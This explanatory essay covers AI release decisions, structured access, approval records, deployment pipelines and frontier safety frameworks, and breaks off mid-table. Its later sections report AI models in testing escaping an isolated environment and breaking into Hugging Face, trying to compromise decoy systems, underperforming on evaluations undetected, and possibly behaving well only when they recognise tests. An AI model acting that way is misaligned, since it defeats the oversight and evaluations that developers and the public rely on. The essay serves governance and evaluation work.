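# Release approval and access control for AI systems: records, authentication and the conditions for deployment

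## What is a release decision, and what can still be controlled after it?

A release decision is an organisation's choice about whether to make a specific version of an AI system available, to whom and under what conditions. Companies that train large AI models make these decisions before a new model reaches the public. Other organisations make them too, for example when a hospital gives its doctors a program that drafts letters, or when a bank puts a chatbot on its website. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can change it, limit it or switch it off when problems appear, but it gives up most of those options once it lets the public download the model.

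### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Most current models learn to do this from data during training. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run and modify the model.

People rarely use an AI model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. The distinction between a model and a system also matters in law. The European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act counts an interface as a component of a system, so a model with an interface will usually be an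 AI system under the Act.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Some safeguards are built into the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the surrounding system, such as input and output filters, limits on each account, and staff who look for signs of abuse. Safeguards in the surrounding system work only while the provider (the organisation that makes the system available) runs the system itself, because anyone who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere can leave these safeguards out.

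When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, other software reaches it through an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns answers. The rules for those requests form an application programming interface, or API. A software company can use the endpoint to build a product for lawyers without holding the model's weights, and a law firm can buy that product. All three have a release decision to make. The developer can alter the model, the software company can alter the product, and the law firm can choose which of its staff may use the product and for which cases.

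The AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. Under the definitions reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. The law firm is a deployer. The software company is the provider of the product that carries its name, and merely selling a product does not make it a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or model available on the EU market.

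### From GPT-2 to structured access

Until 2019, developers of language models mostly published their work in full. OpenAI instead released GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in stages, because it feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. OpenAI published the version with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers of a model) in February 2019, the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

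OpenAI intended the nine months for study. Four research groups examined the larger versions, some receiving the model under a legal agreement and others using a secure interface. They studied human susceptibility to machine-written disinformation, use by extremists, bias, and the detection of generated text. OpenAI's staff also monitored public forums, where they found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, and concluded that the remaining versions could be released. The monitoring gave reasonable evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about governments or organised criminals, whose activity the staff acknowledged was hard to observe. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated the model and one group had published its version, so further delay would have achieved less and less.

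Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that staged publication of this kind controls the wrong thing. A small GPT-2 was less dangerous mainly because it was worse at everything, and OpenAI could not control what people did with it once they had downloaded it. Shevlane therefore classed the episode as selective disclosure of information, which the giver cannot take back and recipients can pass on. Disclosure also gives only coarse control over use. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code, which produces text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could then either get no text at all or find substitute code online and get everything.

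Structured access starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. The developer keeps the file and lets people use the model remotely, subject to two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how often. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. OpenAI approved its users and sorted their purposes into those it generally allowed, such as extracting keywords, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts.

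An obvious objection is that this arrangement leaves a great deal of power with a few companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that a free download lets each user use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. This reply is sound but incomplete, because somebody would still have to build the institutions it describes, and without them the company that holds the weights sets the rules.

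### Checking who is calling

Shevlane compares access to a hosted model to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. This comparison helps distinguish three checks that people often confuse.

A new employee shows a passport to the personnel office, which then issues a card. This step is identity verification, which establishes which real person the card belongs to. Every morning, the card reader at the entrance checks that the card is genuine and belongs to a current account, which is authentication. At the laboratory door, a card reader checks whether that account may enter the room, which is authorisation. If the employee lends the card to a friend, the friend can open all the same doors, because the card readers don't check who is carrying the card.

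A customer's software usually authenticates to an API endpoint by sending a secret key with each request. If opening an account takes only an email address, a provider can authenticate every request correctly and still not know who its customers are. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, lists identity or eligibility checks among the baseline practices for advanced models behind a restricted API, along with content filters and rate limits.

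### How much control each release channel leaves

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access in place of a simple choice between open and closed: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. A fully open release includes the training data and code as well as the weights. At more open levels, outsiders can study and audit the system more easily, but the developer finds it harder to contain the risks. "Staged" fits a little awkwardly in the series because it describes a timetable, while the other five describe a form of access. A developer can stage a release through an API, just as OpenAI staged its downloads.

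Graded release is now common for the most capable hosted models. Bengio and colleagues list a similar range of options, with a separate level for APIs that let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own needs. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some developers reserve particular capabilities for vetted users through trusted access programmes.

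For control, the levels reduce to four release channels: internal use, vetted partners, hosted public access and open weights. The vetted-partner channel needs two rows because control depends heavily on whether the partner receives a login or a copy of the model.

| Release channel | Can the provider identify users? | Change safeguards? | Observe misuse? | Withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
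| Internal use | Yes, through staff accounts | Yes | Yes, if it keeps and reads logs | Yes |
| Vetted partners, hosted | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as the agreement allows monitoring | Yes |
| Vetted partners, with a copy of the weights | Only the original recipients | Only if the partner installs the change | Only through the partner's reports | Only by relying on the agreement |
| Hosted public access | Accounts always, real identities only after verification | Yes, for all users at once | In part | Yes |
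| Open weights | No | Not in copies already downloaded | No | No |

A developer that uses a model only internally keeps every control over it unless someone steals the weights. A thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy, and the developer could do nothing about it. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

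Access control is weaker once partners hold copies of a model. Solaiman considers restrictions on downloadable models unreliable because researchers share material within their own circles and the developer cannot see this sharing, though the restrictions still create some barrier. In 2022, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

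The table is most likely to mislead about hosted public access. The provider can protect every user within hours by changing a filter, and it can block an account or remove a capability that turns out to be harmful. But it has a more limited view of how people use the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, which makes some misuse difficult to detect. If the public uses the model through another company's application, the provider may see only one account for thousands of people. A customer can also collect a model's answers and train a new model on them, which Shevlane calls model stealing. Quotas on requests can make this harder but can't prevent it. Withdrawal ends further use of the original model, but not of a new model trained on its answers.

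With open weights, the provider loses all four controls. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual malicious users, but determined ones can find the model elsewhere or keep it on their own machines. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Researchers have tried to build protection into the weights themselves, for instance by encrypting them or by making the model fail if altered. Shevlane called control over local copies "an uphill struggle", and four years later Bengio and colleagues still describe the effect of tamper-resistant training against real attacks as uncertain. When a developer should still offer weights for download is a separate question that depends heavily on the benefits for research, privacy and smaller organisations.

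At every level of release, a provider's control over a model is distinct from the model's reach. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have the money, equipment and skill to use it. They calculated that running Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000, while a good chat interface opens a closed model to people with almost no technical knowledge. A hosted model may therefore reach far more people who want to misuse it than a downloadable one, though its provider can respond to them.

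The control a developer keeps by withholding a model's weights may also be temporary. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, a developer that keeps a dangerous capability behind an endpoint has roughly that long before others can download a comparable model. The delay is worth having if defenders use the time.

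### The four things a release decision settles

The first is the exact version. A product name is not specific enough, because developers now improve models substantially after the initial training, including by letting a model use more computing power for each answer. The same weights can therefore perform quite differently with a new setting or tool, and tests of one configuration may provide little information about another. Partnership on AI asks for another review whenever an update significantly expands what a model can do.

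The decision also sets the channel through which people can use the model, and moving to another channel calls for a new decision. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through a hosted interface and opened an API seven months later. The API let outside developers build the same model into their own products, for users OpenAI had never dealt with.

A release decision also includes conditions on who may use the system, for which purposes, at what volume and with which safeguards switched on. For a bank or a hospital, these conditions are often the largest part of the decision, since its supplier has already decided most of the rest.

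The final item in a release decision is the grounds for withdrawal. Partnership on AI recommends that providers set criteria in advance for restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending all use while they repair it, and retiring it permanently. A provider of a hosted model can do any of these. A release decision for open weights can include almost no grounds for withdrawal, so it has to rest entirely on the evidence gathered before release.

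## What should a release approval record contain?

A release approval record states what an organisation approved, who approved it, on what evidence, under which conditions and until when. Putting the decision in writing lets other people check it later and lets software enforce parts of it. The main laws and standards each require some of this information, but none prescribes the whole record. The twelve fields below combine their requirements with ordinary software engineering practice.

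### The fields and the failures they prevent

A release approval record should first identify the exact version approved. If an engineer fixes a late bug and forgets to change the label, two different files can both be "version 2.1", and the organisation may release the one that nobody tested. To prevent this, the record should include a cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one of a model's billions of numbers gives a completely different one. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the record. A match shows that the file is identical to the approved one, but not that it is safe. An organisation that rents a hosted model doesn't have the model file and can't compute its hash, so it has to record the supplier's version identifier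 and trust the supplier not to change the model behind it.

The configuration field lists everything besides the weights that affects the model's behaviour. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the tools the model can use, such as a search engine or a patient database, and the filters on its inputs and outputs. Without this field, one team may test the model with a strict filter and another may release it with a loose one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*, treats variants with different tools or safeguards as different versions of a model. Companies that sign the Code must describe those versions and supply the system prompt.

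The record should state the system's intended and excluded uses, so that approval for one purpose is not taken as approval for another. A hospital might approve a program for drafting letters and later find a ward using it to suggest doses. Excluded uses are harder to specify than intended ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Exclusions should also name specific tasks. If the exclusion is only "not for clinical decisions", a doctor would struggle to tell whether the program may draft a discharge letter that will guide another doctor's treatment.

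The record should state the limits of each test result, because a good score can come from a small or unrepresentative test. Suppose reviewers find no dangerous errors in 300 summaries. By a common statistical rule, the upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of cases, or 1% here. A hospital that produces 20,000 summaries a year could therefore still face up to 200 dangerous errors. The Code requires signatories to explain how they ran and scored each test, and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant one, so that a reader can judge whether the test matches its title. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules, treats a single round of tests for dangerous abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better techniques may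 later reveal more.

A release approval record should list the problems that testers found and the developer has not fixed by the release date. Such problems are common, and the approver may never hear of them if the record leaves them out. A useful format for this list is the plan of action and milestones, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a document listing the tasks still to do, the resources they need and the dates for completing them. The record should also name an owner for each finding and state whether the approver accepted it outright or on a condition.

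A release approval record should have a separate field for residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, because an approver who sees only test scores can sign without considering the harm. The field should contain a plain description of who could be harmed, how and roughly how often, whatever method the organisation uses to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

The record should state the conditions of access, which limit the release to uses that the evidence supports. A trial with 40 doctors on two wards is weak support for opening a system to 3,000 staff. Someone must be able to check each condition. For example, an administrator can verify that only accounts from four wards can sign in, but nobody can verify that staff follow an instruction to "use with care".

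A release approval record should contain the approver's name, their role and the date of approval, so that departments don't each assume another has agreed. The Code requires only an account of how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The record should also name the approver because a person who has to sign has a reason to read what they are approving.

The record should also include any objections, preferably in the objector's own words. Otherwise an objection can disappear as several people edit the draft, and after an accident nobody can establish what the approver knew. The Code lists open challenge of risk decisions as a sign of a healthy company, but doesn't require signatories to report objections. Staff may file vague objections to protect themselves, but asking each objector what evidence would resolve their objection makes this less likely.

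An approval record should include an expiry date so that the approval does not outlast the evidence behind it. Someone must then renew the approval to keep the system running, whereas a system with only a review date keeps running if everyone forgets the review. The Code sets a review date. Signatories generally update the report on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

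A rollback target is the approved version that users return to if the new one fails. Staff who look for it only during an emergency may find that someone has deleted it or that it no longer works with the current database. For a first release, the target may be the old manual procedure.

The last field lists the triggers for a new review. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, its framework requires a written justification that includes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The Code contains nearly the same rule. This rule is valuable because approvers know at release which assumptions they relied on, but may have forgotten them a year later. If an approval assumes that doctors read every draft before signing it, the trigger could be an audit that finds many drafts signed within seconds.

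### Which documents record a decision?

Developers already publish model cards, which briefly describe a model's intended uses and limitations, and system cards, which are longer reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. Neither has fixed contents, and Ziosi and colleagues describe their adoption as uneven. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the card for its model GPT-4o covers work with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages, and the card for o1 includes findings from two independent laboratories. A card can include this much detail without explaining why the company considered the remaining risk acceptable.

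California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, also does not require that explanation. The law, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their transparency report must give the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under their own safety framework. A system card that includes all this satisfies the reporting requirement. These large developers must publish the framework separately, and it must describe how they review assessments when deciding whether to deploy. The public can therefore see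 the procedure and a summary of the evidence, but the developer need not publish its reasons for deciding, on that evidence, to deploy.

The EU's Safety and Security Model Report comes much closer to a decision record. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, this part of the Code concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Their report must justify in detail the decision to accept the risks, and it must state the safety margins, the limits of each safeguard and how the company decided to proceed. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. But the report covers only severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and not an ordinary mistake in a medical letter. The Code also lets companies keep their key decisions in several places and compile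 them only when the EU's AI Office asks, so a company could comply without having a single page that its own engineers can consult.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), which sets out how US federal agencies approve computer systems, separates evidence from decision most clearly. Staff assemble an authorisation package, and a senior authorising official decides. NIST's *authorization package* definition lists the minimum contents: an executive summary, security and privacy plans, assessments of the security and privacy controls, and any relevant plan of action. Rise8's *Policy* page, which reprints parts of the framework, gives the possible decisions. The official can grant or deny an ordinary system an authorisation to operate. An agency can also issue an authorisation to use, accepting another organisation's existing package for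 a system that a federal body has already authorised.

The last arrangement is like that of a hospital that buys an AI product and relies partly on its supplier's tests. The hospital still has to decide for itself, because those tests did not cover its patients or its prompt. NIST's package covers security and privacy but does not address whether the system's output is correct, and even a perfectly secure system can write a wrong summary.

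ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems in organisations of any size that provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023). One of its controls requires an organisation to document a deployment plan and meet the appropriate requirements before deployment (Aviso Consultancy, *AI system deployment*). Another requires event logs at least while the system is in use (Aviso Consultancy, *AI system recording of event logs*). The University of Edinburgh's lecture *Implementation of 42001* notes that the life-cycle controls leave many details undefined. An organisation can include an approval record in its deployment plan, but it has to choose most of the fields itself.

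| Document | Configuration | Open findings | Reasons for accepting risk | Who decided | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | No fixed rule |
| California transparency report | No | Only as part of summarised results | No | No | New report for a substantially modified model |
| EU Model Report | Yes | Test results and limits of safeguards | Yes | The process, without a required name | On listed triggers, and usually every six months |
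| NIST package and decision | Yes, through the system boundary and plans | Yes, with dates | Yes, for security and privacy | Authorising official | By date or after an event |
| ISO/IEC 42001 deployment plan | Left largely to the organisation | Left largely to the organisation | Left largely to the organisation | Left largely to the organisation | Left largely to the organisation |

The documents also differ on how long an organisation should keep its records. The Code requires signatories to retain technical documentation for at least ten years after they place a model on the market. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, recommends keeping records throughout development and deployment and for some years afterwards, citing proposals of three years and of at least seven. The longer period seems wiser for medicine or lending, where people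 may discover harm late.

### Why unchanged weights can need fresh approval

Earlier test results no longer describe the system in use once its prompt, permissions or filter changes, even if the weights are identical. If a hospital adds "keep the summary under 200 words" to the prompt, the model may leave out an allergy to save space. If the hospital lets the assistant write directly into the medication list, nurses may act on an error that a doctor would have caught in a draft. A looser filter can let through drafts that the old one would have blocked.

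The Code requires an updated Model Report when a change materially undermines the justification for accepting the risks. Examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power for each answer, and new ways of building the model into other systems. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. OpenAI reports that changes to application code or infrastructure may lead it to repeat its adversarial tests, and that a risk it accepts in one product may be too high in another.

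The record should state which changes require a complete review and which need only a targeted one, because a complete review of every small edit would soon exhaust the reviewers. NIST's rules on reauthorisation are a sensible model. As Rise8 reproduces them, an event that raises risk above the accepted level can lead to a complete review or to a targeted one that fits the event. A hospital could rerun a fixed set of 100 difficult cases after any change to the prompt, and reserve the complete review for new tools, new groups of patients or a new underlying model. It should write these rules into the record before anyone wants to make a change, when there is less pressure to call the change minor.

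### Making the record binding

An approval record in a shared folder can't stop anyone from releasing something other than what was approved. A model registry links the record more closely to the release by listing each version in a database with its files, test results and approval status, such as "awaiting review", "approved" or "withdrawn".

An approval status can be a weak control if the software doesn't enforce it. DataRobot's *Model deployment approval workflow*, a manual for a commercial product that runs predictive models, describes a process in which an administrator reviews new deployments and later changes, such as replacing a model. The person who creates a deployment cannot approve it from the same account, and the software records who made and reviewed each change. Yet a deployment with the status "NEEDS APPROVAL" can still make predictions, and DataRobot only recommends that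 users contact the administrator first. Once the administrator approves the deployment, the software marks later predictions as approved, so a customer can enforce approval by building a program that rejects any prediction without the mark.

A deployment pipeline, the set of programs that moves software into use, can enforce the advice. At approval, a program lists the hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the filter settings in one file, called a manifest. The manifest's own hash goes into both the record and the registry. When an engineer later tries to release the system, the pipeline recomputes all the hashes and looks for a matching entry. It blocks the release if it finds no match, the entry lacks approval for that release channel or the approval has expired. Changing one word of the prompt changes the manifest's hash, so the pipeline blocks the edited system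 even though the weights are the same.

The running system has to check the approval's expiry date regularly, because an approval can lapse after release. In an emergency, staff need a quick way to tighten a filter or return to an approved version, with a review afterwards. The engineers who want to release a system should not have permission to switch off the approval check.

The pipeline can do less for a customer when a supplier hosts the model. The hospital can hash its own prompt and filters, but the supplier could change the weights without changing that hash. A contract can require advance notice of changes. The hospital can also run a small set of standard cases every day and investigate if the results shift, though a small test will miss subtle changes.

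The organisation also needs a log that nobody can alter undetected, or someone could backdate an approval after an accident. A common method is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every later hash, so the organisation should regularly send the newest hash to someone outside that person's control, such as an external auditor. The method reveals later tampering, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was written.

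### A worked record

The following record is invented, including the hospital, people, product and figures. It is for an AI assistant that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Version | Discharge assistant 2.1, on the supplier's hosted model "summary-2026-08". Hash of the hospital's manifest: begins 7c1e90ab |
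| Configuration | System prompt 14. Read-only access to notes, laboratory results and the medication list. A filter blocks drafts without an allergy section |
| Intended use | Drafts for adult inpatients, which a doctor corrects and signs |
| Excluded uses | Children, intensive care, dose suggestions, letters without a doctor's signature |
| Test results | Two doctors checked 400 drafts from past admissions and found no invented medicines. Limits: one hospital, and no patients transferred from elsewhere |
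| Open finding | Three drafts omitted the fact that doctors had stopped a medicine. All three came from the 50 stays longer than 14 days. Accepted on condition that the software refuses such stays. Owner: head of clinical software. Repair and retest due 15 January 2027 |
| Residual risk | A doctor may miss an omission, and the patient may resume a harmful medicine. No such omission in 350 shorter stays, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.9% |
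| Conditions of access | 60 doctors on four wards, through hospital accounts. A pharmacist checks every draft for stays of 8 to 14 days until 1 December 2026 |
| Approver | Dr Helen Marsh, medical director, 1 October 2026 |
| Dissent | Chief pharmacist: "Set the limit at 7 days. We tested only 30 stays of 8 to 14 days." Would withdraw the objection after 200 clean cases |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |
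| Rollback target | Version 1.4, approved until 30 June 2027. If that fails, doctors write summaries by hand |
| New review | Any change to the model, prompt, tools or filter; any confirmed harm to a patient; an audit in which doctors signed over 5% of drafts within 20 seconds |

The condition on the open finding is strong because the software has a record of how long each patient has stayed and can block the request. A notice to doctors to take extra care with long stays would depend on busy people remembering it.

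The chief pharmacist's point is also statistically sound, because thirty cases without an omission are compatible with a true omission rate of nearly 10%. The medical director kept the 14-day limit but added the pharmacist's check, which protects patients while the hospital collects the missing cases. A record without a dissent field would show the check but not the reason for it, and a later manager might cancel the check to save time.

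### Will the record become paperwork?

A familiar objection to approval records is that staff in large organisations copy last year's answers into this year's form, and the approver signs it without reading it. A completed form can then do some harm, because it makes an unexamined release look careful. The evidence that documentation helps is modest. NTIA argues that it makes developers think harder about the effects of their systems, but supports this with comments from companies and interest groups rather than with measurements.

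The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for sensitive US government computer systems, directs staff to focus authorisation documents on the information decision makers need to decide based on risk, and does not dictate a template (CNSS, 2017). A release record can follow the same principle if it fits on a page and links to the full test reports.

The objection is weaker for fields that software enforces. If an engineer enters the wrong hash, the pipeline refuses the release, and if everyone ignores the expiry date, the system stops. No such check applies to descriptions of residual risk or excluded uses, so people can fill them with stock phrases. An organisation can sample old records to see whether any entry in these descriptive fields delayed a release, added a condition or led to a refusal. If none did over several years, either every system was safe or the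 reviewers were not really deciding anything.

A tool that suggests meeting times needs fewer tests and a shorter record than one that drafts medical letters. The EU Code lets smaller companies put less detail in their Model Reports. Developers who face several sets of rules can reuse material across them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code and also on California's law.

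### What can an organisation publish?

A complete record would help attackers. It might contain the exact rules of a filter, the requests that got past it in testing, or a weakness that engineers have not yet fixed. It may also contain trade secrets and the names of junior staff.

Both the EU Code and California's law deal with this by separating the full document from the public one. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company publishes a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as those concerns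 permit, and keep the original for five years. This helps readers tell whether a test is missing from the record or has been redacted.

A developer can publish most of the fields in some form. It can name the version, the intended and excluded uses, the main test results with their limits, the general nature of the residual risk and the date of the next review without giving an attacker much help. For an open finding, it can state the possible harm and the condition it imposed, then publish the technical details after fixing the problem. The hospital in the example could tell patients that software helps draft their letters, that a doctor signs each one and that the software doesn't handle long stays.

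A developer can publish a hash of the full confidential record on the day of release. Outsiders learn nothing about the contents from it if the record includes a long random number, which prevents them from testing guesses against the hash. A regulator or court that later obtains the record can recompute the hash to confirm that the developer has not changed the record since release.

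## How do organisations decide that a model is safe enough?

Many developers of advanced models publish a frontier safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is safe enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of these frameworks. Broadly, a developer names the harms it wants to prevent, works out which abilities would make those harms likely, tests the model for those abilities and adds safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk and, allowing some margin for error, compares it with the level of risk it will accept. The outcome can be a full release, a restricted release or no release.

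OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers all these steps in about twenty pages. It applies parts of the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### From harms to capability thresholds

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses. These thresholds apply to each incident separately, so a model that helped with thousands of separate frauds could cause losses above $1 billion without any one fraud reaching the threshold.

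The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

Developers cannot measure the harm a model will cause before they release it, so they assess what it can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses three tiers for cyberattacks.

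| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help that people could find in public sources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Lets small organisations attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |

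The tiers for biological and chemical weapons are similar. At tier 2 the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and at tier 3 it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes production without human intervention. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It has no settled tiers for manipulation, where it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

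### When the tests are unclear

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests that measure a model's dangerous abilities indirectly, and it sets in advance the score at which the model may have crossed a threshold. A low score can help show that the model hasn't crossed it, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, because solving practice problems is easier than attacking a defended network. OpenAI therefore also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous abilities and long tests by outside evaluators.

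Even then the evidence can be mixed. In some such cases, OpenAI has treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and is worded almost identically to tier 3 in the table. Under this practice, the developer has to show that a model is harmless, so gaps in the evidence lead to more safeguards instead of fewer. However, OpenAI says only that it has done this out of caution and doesn't promise to do it every time.

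Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced the same difficulty in February 2026 when deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Readers could therefore examine the sabotage argument without first accepting Anthropic's judgement on the threshold.

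Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model attempt a problem several times and keeping the best answer. Without such techniques, a model can seem to fall short of a threshold that it is able to reach.

### What a clean test can prove

After 300 clean cases, the hospital can put an upper limit of about 1% on the model's failure rate, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and for any higher rate it is lower. The exact upper limit after n clean trials, at the same confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

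A 1% upper limit on the failure rate is weak assurance for a popular product, because it still allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, but 300 trials without a failure can't show that. Testers need about 30,000 failure-free trials to bring the limit down to one in 10,000, and about three million to bring it down to one in a million. If the model fails once in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

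A report of zero failures means little without the number of trials. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built tests in which a model faced a very hard task and could try to compromise nearby decoy systems instead of solving it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the post doesn't give the number of tests. With 50 tests, a true rate of nearly 6% would still be plausible, while with 1,000 tests the highest plausible rate would be 0.3%.

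The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the trials, but an attacker will keep changing a request until it works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give about 95%. A real attacker may do better by learning from each refusal, and can pass a working method on to others. To assess misuse, testers therefore need to find out how much skill, time and money a success requires, which a pass rate on a fixed list of requests doesn't measure.

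The bound is also weaker if the model can recognise tests. If it behaves well only when it notices a test, even 300,000 clean trials are no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it does not show that Astra tends to do this without instruction. Tests that look like ordinary work reduce the problem. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding product, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

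### Residual risk and the safety margin

OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm when it assesses residual risk. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year seriously attempt to misuse a model, the safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in 50 of those who get through would cause severe harm. The expected number of severe incidents is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If the safeguards actually stop only 95%, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 a year.

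A company that accepts at most 0.5 incidents a year would release the model under the first estimate but not the second. A safety margin requires the risk to stay within the limit even if the estimate is wrong by a plausible amount. If 95% is plausible, the company needs better safeguards or fewer users before releasing the model.

OpenAI says it doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further measures reduce that risk enough. Its framework gives numbers for the severity of harm, but not for the probability of harm OpenAI will accept or the size of its margins, so an outsider can't check whether a particular model was within the limit.

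Numerical safety margins are difficult to set. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to leave room for models to grow between rounds of tests. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

### Separate minimums or one total?

A reviewer with scores for several kinds of risk may want to combine them. The invented scores below are out of 100, and higher is better.

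| Test | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses help with biological weapons | 30% | 96 | 82 |
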